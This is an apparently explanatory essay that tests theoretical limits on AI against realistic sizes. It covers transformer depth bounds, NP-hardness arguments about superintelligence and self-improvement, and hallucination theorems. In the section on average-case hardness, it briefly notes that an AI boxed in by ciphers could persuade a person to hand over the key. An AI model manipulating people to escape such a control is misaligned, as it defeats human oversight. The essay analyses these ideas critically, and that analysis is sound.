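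The bound applies only to models with one layer. With a second layer the obstacle in the proof disappears, because the first layer can copy $g(x)$ to the question's position and the second can use it to look up $f$. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers, although they claim in the introduction to have proved that language models cannot compose functions reliably. They suspect that the weakness extends to deeper networks, and they present examples of language models that answer composition questions wrongly on lists far shorter than the theorem requires. These errors come from models with many layers, on inputs below the threshold, so the theorem doesn't explain them.

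The paper also gives a lower bound on the length of a chain of thought. A single layer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ steps to apply a function many times in a row. The constant in the proof is 1/100, so for our layer the bound doesn't require even one step until $n$ reaches about 655 million.

### Many layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the communication argument to any fixed number of layers. Its task is a chain of $L$ lookups in which each result, together with part of the question, selects the entry to read in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse, so the table needed last comes first. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the positions that hold this table have no access to the information that determines which entry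 is needed.

By their main theorem, an $L$-layer transformer fails at this task whenever $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens. Raising both sides to the power $2^{4L} = 16^L$ gives the length we want:

$$n \ge (Hdp)^{16^L} .$$

For one layer with $Hdp = 2^{16}$, this is $2^{256}$ tokens, a number with 78 digits. For two layers it is $2^{4096}$, which has 1,234 digits. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the number has about $10^{39}$ digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) does the same calculation for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family and also concludes that the bound doesn't apply at any physically possible length.

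We can also fix the prompt at a million tokens and ask how small a network would have to be for the theorem to apply. A one-layer network would need $Hdp$ to be at most 2.4, and a two-layer network at most 1.06. Since Chen and colleagues assume that $p$ is at least $\log n$, which is about 20 here, no transformer is that small.

A headline formula can simplify the proof behind it, so it is worth checking against the exact sizes the proof uses. With those sizes, the bound here takes effect at $2^{268}$ tokens for one layer and $2^{2240}$ for two, so the formula is a little too low in one case and far too high in the other. Both corrected lengths are still far longer than any real prompt.

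Peng and colleagues' bound is a more useful comparison. For $L = 1$, the task is to look up one value in one table when the last token of the prompt doesn't contain the value. Peng and colleagues remark that their argument also covers this kind of lookup, and for our layer it gives a threshold of about 5,300 entries, more than seventy orders of magnitude below $2^{256}$. Both theorems are correct, but the calculated length depends on how loose the proof's estimates are as well as on what the network can do. A better proof for many layers could lower that length enormously.

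Chen and colleagues write that the theorem "provides theoretical justification for the limitations of Transformers in executing sequential composition". They are referring to experiments where transformers did badly at multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles. The prompts in such tests are short and the models have many layers, so the theorem doesn't predict these failures. The theorem also applies only when the chain has at least as many lookups as the network has layers. For shorter chains, Chen and colleagues show the opposite, that $L+1$ layers of very modest size can do $L$ lookups.

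The task also differs from ordinary reasoning in another way. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the functions in Chen and colleagues' chain take two arguments, and that it seems to be an open problem whether a similar bound holds for plain chains such as "the teacher of the mother of John".

Chen and colleagues' result is still important for theory, and unlike most earlier limits on transformers with several layers, it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. They prove that depth and written steps help with long enough inputs. For a fixed $L$, one extra layer can reduce the size of network needed from a power of $n$ to a power of $\log n$, and a single layer can do the whole chain if it writes down $L$ intermediate results.

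Experiments are needed to show whether they help at ordinary lengths. Kurtulush gave three models of 7 to 32 billion weights the same questions twice, once with room for little more than the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for working. The extra room raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual questions. Kurtulush suggests that the limited depth of a single pass is already a handicap in prompts of a few hundred tokens. The results fit that idea, but also the simpler one that these models learned mathematics from worked solutions and do badly when they have to skip the working. The theorem doesn't apply at these lengths, so it can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

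### How far a given depth is enough

We can also find a lower bound for the threshold by working out up to what length a network of a given depth can certainly succeed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) did this for two problems that, under the usual conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can solve at every length.

One of the problems is recognising a regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can identify in one reading from left to right. Tracking the five cups is a case of this. Merrill and Sabharwal's network works much like the balanced tree of helpers. Each round takes four layers, and the whole network needs

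$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers for inputs of length $n$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The paper's introduction gives the resulting lengths for real models as 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers. Those figures don't round the number of rounds up to a whole number. With rounding, 107 tokens need seven rounds and therefore 33 layers, and 440,000 tokens need 81 layers, in each case one more than the model has. The 32 layers are enough for six rounds, or 64 tokens, and the 80 layers for eighteen rounds, or 262,144 tokens. The paper also gives a simpler and more cautious formula, $2^{(L-9)/4}$ tokens for $L$ layers, and a version of the network that repeats one block of layers and needs $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ layers in total.

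| Layers | Introduction | Layer count with rounding | Cautious formula | Repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 64 | 53 | 4 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 262,144 | about 220,000 | 256 |

Asymptotic notation can hide large differences in reachable length, as the last column shows. Both networks have depth $O(\log n)$, and the only real difference between them is roughly a factor of two in the constant. Reachable length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so doubling the layers per round cuts it from 262,144 to 256.

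*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But even a doubling in depth would greatly increase the length this construction guarantees. By the same arithmetic, going from 80 layers to 160 would raise it from 262,144 tokens to about 275 billion.

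"Constant depth" can be just as misleading. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) had shown earlier, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, that depth of order $\log n$ is enough for every machine with a fixed memory, and that constant depth is enough for the easier ones, including the puzzle with four cups. The constant depth in their general construction grows as $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states. Four cups have 24 arrangements, which gives about 2,600 layers before multiplying by the constant factor that the bound omits. Merrill and Sabharwal's tree needs 85 layers for a million swaps. For the full record of all four cups, the method whose depth grows with input length therefore needs fewer layers at every length that will occur in practice.

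These lengths guarantee success, but a 32-layer network doesn't have to fail at 65 swaps. A better choice of weights might let it handle many more swaps.

### Possible but impractical

The other problem, graph connectivity, is to decide whether a path of links leads from one point (vertex) to another. Merrill and Sabharwal's network first records which pairs of vertices are joined directly, then which are joined by a path of at most two links, then four, and so on. To double the length, it checks for every pair $i$ and $j$ whether the paths already found lead from $i$ to some vertex $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The network needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ vertices, so 32 layers can handle up to 128 vertices and 80 layers up to 2.1 billion. In their introduction, Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits for 80 layers practically unbounded.

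But each check of a triple $(i, k, j)$ needs its own position, so the prompt must contain $n^3$ blank padding tokens after the $n^2$ tokens that describe the graph. That is about 2.1 million padding tokens for 128 vertices and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion vertices.

With a limit of a million tokens, the largest graph that fits has 99 vertices. Thirty-two layers are enough for a graph of that size, so the other 48 layers of an 80-layer model don't let the construction handle a larger one. The construction also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which a standard language model doesn't have. A claim that something is possible at a bounded size therefore needs the same check as a claim that it is impossible, and the check should cover every resource in the formula, not only the one in the title. A real model may not need $n^3$ blanks to find a path, because there may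 be a method that uses fewer.

### Measuring the constants

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks to see whether depth matters in practice as it does in the construction. The task was the 60-rearrangement version of the five-cups problem, known as $A_5$. The network reads a sequence of rearrangements and must give the combined result after each one. They trained on 100 million sequences of length up to 1,024. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers with the width fixed at 512, then varied the width from 128 to 1,024 with the depth fixed at 6. For each setting they recorded $n^*$, the furthest position at which the best of several training runs still reached 95 percent accuracy.

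For the series in depth, the best straight line was

$$\text{depth} = 4.8 \log_2 n^* - 15.8 ,$$

with $r^2 = 0.93$, which means that the line accounts for 93 percent of the variation. About five more layers double the length. Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 with the 4 layers per doubling in their construction and conclude that the trained networks are slightly more wasteful.

That comparison leaves out the other constant. At 24 layers, the line gives a length of about 310 tokens, while the construction guarantees only 16. The trained networks therefore handled inputs roughly twenty times as long as Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-designed network is guaranteed to handle, although they met an easier standard of 95 percent accuracy rather than a correct answer to every input. If the line continued to 32 layers, it would reach about 1,000 tokens, but the experiments included no networks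 that deep.

Extra width helped far less. The fitted line is $n^* = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$ for width $w$, with $r^2 = 0.98$, so each doubling of the width adds about seven tokens. To reach 1,000 tokens with six layers, the width would have to be about $2^{145}$. The theory predicts only that polynomial growth in width is not enough, if TC0 differs from NC1. The finding that width must grow exponentially comes from the experiment, which tested just four widths.

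The measurements have some weaknesses. The networks could not learn from long sequences directly, so Merrill and Sabharwal began with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages. According to the appendix, the stages stopped at 128 in some runs and 512 in others, which seems inconsistent with the figure of 1,024 in the main text. They also did eight training runs at depth 24 and only three at some other depths, and the best of eight results will tend to look better than the best of three. These problems could shift the line, but they are unlikely to explain the large difference between depth and width. The experiment still gives a length for a particular kind of trained network at a stated accuracy, which the impossibility theorem for the same task cannot do.

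### Which bounds take effect early

Peng and colleagues' bound takes effect at short input lengths because it counts the bits that must pass through a channel of known size. It has no hidden constant, and doubling the number of heads only about doubles the list length at which failure must begin. Peng and colleagues say that an earlier result by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, about finding three numbers in a list whose sum is a multiple of a given large number, also takes effect at fairly small prompt sizes. But both theorems cover only one layer, while language models in use have dozens.

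For deeper networks, the input length at which a bound takes effect depends on how the number of layers enters the formula. In Chen and colleagues' theorem it sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound is empty from the first layer on. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound with a much milder dependence for state-space models such as Mamba. An $L$-layer model that composes $L+3$ functions on $N$ values must satisfy $d^2p = \Omega(N/L^3)$, where $d$ is now the size of the model's memory state. With 32 layers, $d = 1{,}000$, $p = 16$ bits and the unknown constant set to one, the bound takes effect at about 500 billion values, which is still far too long for a prompt. With four layers and $d = 64$, the figure falls to about four million, a limit an engineer could imagine meeting.

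The term in a bound that grows with input length may also be small at the lengths used in practice. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* calculates that one pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B has a serial depth of at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens. At the model's longest input, this bound is 11,662, of which the growing term contributes only 340.

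Some bounds don't specify the input length at which they take effect. Peng and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about memory is true, transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot solve certain logic problems, but they say the result holds only above an unknown size. The TC0 results don't give a length either. Yuan and colleagues write that fixed-depth transformers cannot "resolve long-range dependencies", but they give no range, so the claim cannot be tested on any particular prompt. For the five cups and a 32-layer network, some choice of weights works for 64 swaps. If TC0 differs from NC1, there is a limit, but it could lie at a hundred swaps or beyond the length of any prompt.

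## Separating the hardest inputs from typical ones

Unlike the bounds in the previous section, which apply to particular network designs, NP-hardness applies to every kind of program. But an NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case, and the hardest inputs may not be ones that anyone needs to solve. This weakens the argument that even a very capable AI would gain little from its intelligence because the important problems are NP-hard.

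### The argument and its premises

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam argued against the idea that an AI could quickly redesign itself into something godlike. He wrote that the difficulty of most real-world problems grows much faster than their size, and suggested that this is also true of designing a better mind.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that some mathematical problems will "always be challenging or even impossible for computers to solve". He concluded that people who can extend what computers can solve need not fear a lack of work, at least for now.

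Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses the idea in arguing against extreme measures to stop superintelligence. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", because it has no technical definition, but that computer scientists can prove them about hardness. In his view, hard problems will limit any AI as they limit us, and engineers could add more of them to constrain it, much as cryptographers use hard problems to protect messages.

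The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, wrote out the steps that lead from hard problems to a weak AI. In shortened form they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
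5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences, even added up over all AIs.

The conclusion depends on every step, and Gwern considers each one questionable or false. Hertling (2014) replies to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* and compares the wider debate to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

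### Twenty cities

The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, and popular accounts usually illustrate this by counting routes. Sikka and Sikka, for example, use a 20-city tour as a case where an answer is hard to check. If we fix the starting city and ignore the direction of travel, 20 cities have

$$\frac{19!}{2} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{16}$$

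routes. A computer that compares a billion routes per second would need almost two years.

But there is no need to compare them all. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method based on a simple observation. Once we know which cities the salesperson has visited and where she is now, the order of the earlier visits makes no difference to the rest of the trip, so we can keep the shortest version and discard the others. Let $C(S, j)$ be the length of the shortest path that leaves home, visits every city in the set $S$ and ends at city $j$. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance from $i$ to $j$, then for sets of two or more cities

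$$C(S, j) = \min_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \big[\, C(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + d(i, j) \,\big].$$

There are about $2^n$ sets, with up to $n$ choices for the last city and $n$ for the one before it, so the method takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps. For 20 cities that is $4.2 \times 10^8$, or less than half a second at a billion steps per second. The answer is the exact optimum, as it would be if every route were compared. As with schoolbook matrix multiplication, the larger figure was the number of steps in one method, and the problem can be solved in fewer.

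| Cities | Routes to compare | Held–Karp steps | Held–Karp time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6.1 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | $1.0 \times 10^{46}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 days |
| 60 | $6.9 \times 10^{79}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 130,000 years |

Held–Karp's running time still grows exponentially, which makes it impractical by 60 cities. Yet Gwern reports that people have solved instances of up to 85,900 cities. Standard exact methods for large instances start with an easier problem that drops some of the rules for a valid tour. The best answer to the easier problem cannot be longer than the best real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The software then restores the rules that the answer breaks, a few at a time, and splits the problem into cases when needed. When the lower bound reaches the length of a tour already found,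 that tour must be optimal. Nobody has proved that this finishes in reasonable time on every map, and if P differs from NP, it can't always be fast.

A lower bound is also useful when the software never finds the optimum, because it limits how much longer a known tour can be than the best one. Gwern gives the example of a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 percent of optimal, which is equivalent to less than five extra kilometres on a trip of 10,000 kilometres.

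### Ways round the worst case

Satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, shows how different typical inputs can be from the worst ones. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen on software that solves planning problems by translating them into formulas. One formula had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses (conditions that must all hold). The number of ways to set the variables has about six million digits, but the program found a valid plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. It never had to undo a choice, so the formula was easy. Rintanen's examples are competition benchmarks, and he calls the largest ones extreme cases, but Gwern notes that people also use such solvers routinely in computer security and theorem proving.

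Some small formulas are very hard for SAT solvers. For example, a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no sharing needs only 420 variables. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind most of today's solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of holes grows. A person can refute them at once by counting the pigeons and holes. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which again depends on the method used.

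Another way around the difficulty is to accept a nearly optimal answer, though how well this works depends on the problem. Suppose each clause joins three different variables with "or", some perhaps negated. Only one of the eight ways to set those variables makes the clause false, so setting every variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas where some setting satisfies every clause. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* is therefore right that a higher standard for "good enough" can make the work grow exponentially. But Håstad's theorem is also about the worst case, and a solver may do far better on the formulas people give it.

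Randomness can help too. Quicksort, a common sorting method, usually takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, but simple versions take about $n^2$ on certain lists. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps versus a trillion. Gwern points out that an attacker can exploit such a weakness by submitting the slow lists on purpose. If the program chooses at random which item to compare the others with, no list is reliably slow, so an attacker who can't predict the choices can't prepare one. Random choices often speed up searches on NP-hard problems, though most complexity theorists doubt that randomness alone could make these problems easy in the worst case.

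Everyday problems often have structure that a general hardness proof doesn't take into account. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* includes packing a suitcase under a weight limit, and notes that $n$ items allow $2^n$ combinations. For 100 items, that is about $10^{30}$. But if the limit is 23 kilograms and we weigh everything to the nearest 10 grams, there are only 2,300 possible weights up to the limit. A program can go through the items one by one and record the highest value it can pack at each weight, which takes about 230,000 steps. The problem is hard only when the weights have far more digits than a luggage scale shows.

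The same post describes a driver with eight errands and a three-hour route, and states that knowing whether a shorter route exists is NP-hard. Eight errands can be done in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, and a phone can compare them all almost instantly. The problem is NP-hard only when the number of errands has no limit.

Finally, it may be possible to change the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are and don't have to see as well as a human driver. Similarly, a commenter on the suitcase example says that a traveller can leave something behind or buy more luggage.

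### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1998 theorists proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in a simplified model, where the protein is a string of two kinds of beads on a grid. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that had stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. In a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes, he added that some important cases are exponentially difficult.

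The AI system AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures as accurately as experiments do. According to *Introductory Notes* (2026), from the journal *Dædalus*, a typical protein has far too many possible configurations to search, but AlphaFold avoided computationally intensive simulations by learning from data. Its developers released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which is nearly all known proteins.

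The bead model is as hard to solve after AlphaFold as it was before. The hardness proof uses specially constructed strings of beads whose best fold encodes the answer to another hard problem. Evolution tends to remove proteins that can't settle into a shape, because organisms have little use for them. Natural proteins also belong to families, so the structure of one gives clues about its relatives. And biologists want a shape that is close to correct and don't need proof that its energy is the lowest possible. Because the theorem was about arbitrary strings and exact minima, it was a poor basis for predicting what a program could do with natural proteins.

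As another example, Naam wrote that solving the Schrödinger equation exactly is intractable for systems with more than a few electrons. This is still a serious obstacle in chemistry, but AlphaFold showed that predicting a protein's shape does not require an exact solution.

### What a better solver gains

The claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems is roughly true if the agent's only advantage is faster hardware. In the time one computer takes to solve a 20-city problem with Held–Karp, a computer a million times faster could solve one with about 38 cities using the same algorithm. Better methods help much more, as the 85,900-city tour shows, and we would expect a more intelligent system to find them.

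Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, makes a similar point about heuristics, rules of thumb that work well without a guarantee. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast method for every NP problem. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show whose heuristics are better.

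It also does not follow that much better heuristics exist for every task. If a tour is within 0.0474 percent of optimal, a perfect planner can shorten it by at most 0.0474 percent. A superintelligence would gain almost nothing on that tour because existing software is already so good.

Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI were chess and Go. Gwern notes that programs easily beat the best people at Go, even though working out who wins is possibly harder than anything in NP. That hardness result applies to boards of unlimited size. Hard problems in mathematics likewise don't guarantee work for mathematicians, since AI might solve the ones that can be solved. Naam's September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

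Small advantages can also have large effects, especially in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Chess is a favourable example because the winner takes everything and the games are repeated, whereas a one percent improvement in packing suitcases would change very little.

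Naam's argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on NP-hardness at all. His main example assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the *square* of its intelligence, which is polynomial and so counts as easy in complexity theory. We can reconstruct his figures. Give the human team intelligence 1, and suppose that it builds an AI of intelligence 2. This takes $2^2 = 4$ units of effort. In the same time, an AI of intelligence $I$ can supply $4I$ units, so the intelligence of the next AI is

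$$\sqrt{4I} = 2\sqrt{I} .$$

Starting from 2, the values rise to 2.83, then 3.36, and approach 4. These are Naam's gains of about 40 and 19 percent, and the overall gain is limited to a doubling. In an earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, the new AI was only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer. Leaving out the factor of 4 under the square root gives $\sqrt{2}$, about 70 percent of 2. Gwern objects that this cannot be right, since an AI could at least copy itself.

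The ceiling in the corrected version depends on two assumptions that no theorem supports. The first is that every generation has the same resources apart from its intelligence. With ten times the hardware or time, the ceiling rises from 4 to 40, and Gwern criticises the assumption for this reason. The second is that difficulty grows as $I^2$. If it grows as $I^{1.1}$ instead, progress still levels off, but at $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times the original team's intelligence. Naam would be right to call that "not a takeoff" by his definition, but it would still transform the world. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Adams's complaint also applies, because nobody can say what the exponent is without a technical definition of intelligence.

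Naam's recent essays rely on measurements instead. In September 2026 he estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His next essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, addresses a reply that Gwern also makes, that AI could have large effects through the number of copies alone. Naam accepts that more agents get through many problems faster, but argues that their gains shrink quickly on harder problems. He also warns that the data are limited. This is a better kind of argument than the one from complexity classes, because new data could show that it is wrong.

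### Problems that are hard on average

Adams has a stronger case when he turns to cryptography. A problem is hard on average if every fast method fails on nearly all inputs drawn at random in some specified way. Factoring is the usual example. To make a key for the RSA cipher, a program picks two large random primes and multiplies them. No one has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, even for typical keys.

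NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that the inputs a cipher generates are hard. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a cipher based on a version of the suitcase problem, which is NP-hard. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later by exploiting a hidden structure that made the cipher's inputs easy to solve. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that secure ciphers exist, though a practical fast method for NP-hard problems would break nearly all ciphers in use. Adams doesn't separate worst-case hardness from average-case hardness. The hard problems he lists, such as the travelling salesperson, are NP-complete (NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check), but the reliability he wants for his barriers comes from average-case assumptions about ciphers.

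Those assumptions are unproved, and some depend on the type of computer, since a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Still, they are a reasonable basis for prediction. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, so a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Greater intelligence helps only if the cipher has a flaw, and specialists have spent decades looking for flaws in the main ciphers.

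An attacker can often avoid having to solve the hard problem. Gwern describes how, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped private cables and stole keys. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important parts of a system's security. The proposal to box in an AI with hard problems has the same weakness. A strong cipher could keep the AI from reading a file without the key, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to hand over the key.

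### When hardness is informative

Gwern's criticism can be taken too far. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human capabilities, though its author expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence. One reader who recommended Gwern's essay online first argued that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI can do with it. Another reader replied that the known complexity of sorting is good evidence that sorting is easy, and that the complexity of simulating quantum mechanics is good evidence that it is hard. The first reader later withdrew the strong claim. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* takes the opposite side, but its author mostly agreed with Gwern in the comments and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

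Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the resources a computation requires can matter as much to philosophy as whether the computation is possible at all. The same is true in engineering, provided the resources are measured on inputs that actually occur.

A hardness result is most informative when something reliably produces hard inputs. Cryptographic key generators do this by design, and attackers do it by searching for inputs that make a system fail. A website under attack has to plan for the worst possible request, which a delivery company doesn't have to do for maps. Hardness also matters more when an almost correct answer is useless, as with a decryption key that has one wrong bit, than when it is still good, as with a route that is one percent too long.

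The best evidence of whether an AI could do a particular task is usually how well existing software handles inputs of the relevant size and kind. If software already handles them well, as it does when planning a route for eight errands or packing a suitcase, the task's complexity class is no reason to expect an AI to fail. If specialists have tried for decades and still fail on typical inputs, as with factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, we should expect a more capable system to have trouble too, even without a proof that the task is hard.

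## Checking what the definitions in a proof cover

Before researchers can prove anything about "hallucination" or "self-improvement", they have to define the term exactly. That definition can differ from the ordinary meaning, so a theorem can be correct and still not support its headline. A reader can check the definition without following the rest of the proof.

### One wrong answer among infinitely many

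*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that no design, training method or prompt can eliminate hallucination from language models. It starts with a "ground truth function" $f$, which gives a single correct output $f(s)$ for every possible input text $s$. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from $f(s)$ on at least one input, which may be one that nobody will ever type.

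The definition of hallucination is also broader than ordinary usage in other ways. If $f$ answers "Fish." to a question about sharks, a model that replies "A shark is a fish" has hallucinated. Read literally, the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, although Xu and colleagues write later that a model that never answers never hallucinates. "Language model" is defined just as broadly and covers every program that takes in text and always returns text, including a spell checker.

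The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem. It starts from a list of models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ that a program could print, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. Xu and colleagues note that one such list contains every existing language model, because they all run in polynomial time. We then list every possible input and write each model's answers in a row. With yes-or-no answers, the corner of the table might look like this:

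| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| $h_1$ | no | **no** | yes | no |
| $h_2$ | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| $h_3$ | no | yes | no | **no** |
| $f$ | no | yes | no | yes |

We get the bottom row by going down the diagonal and reversing each answer. Model $h_0$ is therefore wrong about $s_0$, $h_1$ about $s_1$, and so on. When more than two answers are possible, we can choose $f(s_i)$ to differ from the answers of every model up to $h_i$. Each model $h_k$ is then wrong about every input from $s_k$ onwards, which is how Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors.

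The values in the bottom row come from the models' answers, not from facts about the world. Sharks are fish whatever the models reply, but $f(s_2)$ is "no" only because $h_2$ answered "yes". The theorem shows that for any such list of models, we can construct a function that every model on the list gets wrong for at least one input. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination must be inevitable there too. But the theorem implies an error in practice only if someone asks the models to compute $f$.

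No program can print a list of exactly those programs that always return an answer. For their most general theorem, Xu and colleagues therefore take one model at a time and construct a different function for each, which another model might get right. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version, in which a single set of truths makes every program wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute all the correct answers for those truths, because one that did would itself count as a language model that never hallucinates.

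The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds "profound practical implications" in the theorem and concludes that developers should aim to reduce hallucination instead of eliminating it. That may be good advice, but the proof gives no error rate and so supports it only weakly. Xu and colleagues also say their general theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge from databases or tools.

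### How likely the wrong answer is

Suzuki and colleagues argue that diagonal proofs cannot explain the hallucinations people complain about, because the proofs ignore how often each input comes up. They allow several acceptable answers to each question and define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model's answer to a randomly drawn question is not acceptable. They prove that some training method, given enough correct examples, can make this probability as small as we like, whichever answers are acceptable and however the questions are distributed.

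This doesn't contradict the diagonal theorem, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question $s_i$ with probability $1/2^{i+1}$, so that half of all requests are for $s_0$, a quarter for $s_1$, and so on. A model that answers $s_0$ through $s_{19}$ correctly and every later question incorrectly makes infinitely many errors. The probability that a given request gets a wrong answer is $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million.

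The training method in the proof is a "rote memorizer". It stores every question and answer in the training data, and returns an empty reply to any question it has not seen. Most questions are shorter than some length, and there are finitely many texts of that length or less, so with enough data the memorizer will have seen nearly all the questions people ask. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length. If the alphabet has 27 characters and slightly more than 99.5 percent of questions have at most 20 characters, the formula gives about $1.7 \times 10^{34}$ examples for an error rate below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence.

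Suzuki and colleagues describe this method as a tool for the proof and don't insist that anyone use it in practice. They also prove that, without assumptions about language, no other method can succeed with much less data in the worst case. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that real models will become reliable, but it does show that the diagonal argument doesn't imply a minimum error rate above zero. If a model's error rate is a problem, the explanation must be its data, its training or its available computation.

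*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the OpenAI paper with the birthday example, offers such an explanation. It divides plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$, and defines the error rate $\mathrm{err}$ as the probability that the model produces something in $E$. Any language model can also serve as a checker, if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be how often this checker is wrong on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Then

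$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training distribution. The paper argues that $\delta$ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

We test the formula on a model that gives all 365 dates equal probability for each of $N$ people's birthdays. Each statement has probability $1/(365N)$, just under the threshold of $1/(364N)$, so the checker rejects everything and is wrong about the true half. That makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0$. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7253 percent, and the model's actual error rate is $364/365$, or 99.7260 percent.

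The paper gives a rule of thumb for a model that has seen some of the birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong, because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the training text poorly.

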